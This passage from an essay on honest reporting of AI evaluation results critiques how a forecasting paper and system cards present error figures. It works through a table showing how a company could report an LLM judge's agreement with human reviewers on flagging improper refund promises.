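The paper reports the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking in its main results and immediately warns that "Errors of this size limit the reliance one can place on our pipeline", so readers see the number and the warning together.

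Someone who read only the first page would probably trust the forecasts more than the full results justify. The abstract reports that the simulation outperformed a baseline built from adversarially selected prompts, but omits that it was no better on average than assuming no change. The chart below it shows 92% directional accuracy for the nine harmful-content categories, but accuracy across all the tracked categories was 84%. The chart also shows the simulation beating the no-change forecast in 8 of 11 categories, while the full result, 11 of 20, appears only on later pages. The chart's labels do disclose that these comparisons include only large changes.

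OpenAI's later releases show how a promised check can go undone. The company could have compared its GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with live rates if it had kept the old version of its simulation working until the comparison was done. The GPT-5.6 system card gives an error figure only for the simulated environment.

METR's study of code review has a better opening. The title names both the stand-in (passing SWE-bench) and the comparator (being merged), and the text lists conclusions that METR does not draw. The study's weakness is that its error bars leave out the uncertainty in how often maintainers accept human patches.

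### A worked report for the support assistant

Suppose each of the 1,000 conversations consists of a customer's messages to the old scripted chatbot and one new reply from the assistant. The company wants to use judge B after release to decide which conversations staff should read first. Its report could replace the 97% sentence with the following.

| Element | What the company writes | What this prevents |
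|---|---|---|
| Production comparator | Our review team's decisions on live conversations with the new assistant. We have none yet. | Mistaking a test result for a live one |
| Stand-in | Judge B, with its model and prompt fixed on 1 December 2026, applying the current refund policy | Applying the result to a judge or policy that has since changed |
| Cases | A random 1,000 customer messages from October and November, with one new reply to each. We scored all of them, and no verdict was unclear. | Assuming that the test included long disputes, or that someone removed the hard cases |
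| Matching rule | A flag means that the reply promises a refund the policy forbids | Raising agreement by changing the definition |
| Counts | Both flagged 15, only the judge flagged 25, only the reviewers flagged 5, and both passed 955 | Hiding misses behind the many easy passes |
| Agreement | The judge flagged 15 of the reviewers' 20 (75%, interval 53% to 89%) and passed 955 of their 980 (97.4%, interval 96.3% to 98.3%) | Treating a small sample as precise |
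| Noise ceiling | A second team flagged 15 of the same 20 and passed 975 of the 980 | Expecting the judge to match people better than people match each other |
| Known error | The judge's rate is twice the reviewers' rate. We have never checked results from old messages against live conversations. | Quoting the judge's 4% as the true rate |
| Where it fails | It mistakes polite assurances about late refunds for promises and misses "we'll see you right". We haven't tested replies to customers who argue back. | Relying on it in the cases it handles worst |
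| Decision supported | Choosing which conversations staff read first. We will not use it to clear unread conversations or to compare assistants. | Reusing the figure for a purpose it doesn't fit |
| Later check | By 1 March 2027, reviewers will label 1,000 random live conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts, and we will publish the new table | Leaving the stand-in in place indefinitely |

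The noise ceiling can strengthen or weaken the case for the judge. Here it suggests that task difficulty could explain judge B's misses but not its extra false alarms.

In the entry for known error, the company admits that nobody has done the most relevant check. This admission is more useful to a reader than OpenAI's typical error factor of 1.5, which comes from a different product with different graders and users.

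The report also doesn't use the judge's results for the release decision, because the reviewers' own count is better evidence. If the company requires a rate below 3%, even that count doesn't quite show that the requirement is met, because its interval extends to 3.1%.

The later check needs a sample size as well as a date. At a rate of 2%, 1,000 live conversations will contain about 20 bad ones. If the judge found only 10 of them, down from 15 of 20 in the test, the difference could still be due to chance. The same sample would be more informative about false alarms, because a fall in negative agreement from 97.4% to 95% would be too large to explain by chance. To learn much about misses, the company would need perhaps 100 bad conversations, which means labelling about 5,000 in total. It should also decide in advance which result would make it stop using the judge.

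### Which limits belong in the headline

There is good reason to keep the headline short. A busy manager won't read eleven rows, and whoever repeats the result in a meeting will repeat one sentence. A long list of caveats that readers skip may protect the company from criticism without improving anyone's decision. But a short headline still has to include the facts that matter most, and the 97% sentence leaves them out.

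A limit belongs in the headline if a reader who missed it might decide differently. For judge B, that leads to something like this:

"On 1,000 old customer messages, the judge caught 15 of the 20 improper refund promises our reviewers found and raised 25 false alarms. We have not yet tested it on live conversations."

A manager can act on this because it shows that staff who read only flagged conversations will miss some bad ones, that most of what they read will be false alarms, and that both could change after release. Writing "15 of the 20" instead of "75%" also shows that the sample is small. The exact intervals, the noise ceiling and the matching rule can stay in the table, because they matter more to someone checking the result than to someone deciding how to staff the review team.

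The right headline depends on the decision. If the company were using the judge to estimate how often the assistant makes improper promises, the headline would have to say that the judge's estimate was twice the reviewers' rate. If it were using the judge to compare two assistants, the headline would have to say whether reviewers had checked the judge on both. If the evidence can't support the decision at all, the headline should say so, and the agreement figure should go in the table.

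Short headlines let the writer choose the most flattering statistic. Judge B's report could lead with its 97.4% negative agreement, which is accurate but nearly useless for finding bad conversations. The company can guard against this by choosing the headline statistic and the cases it will cover before anyone sees the results.
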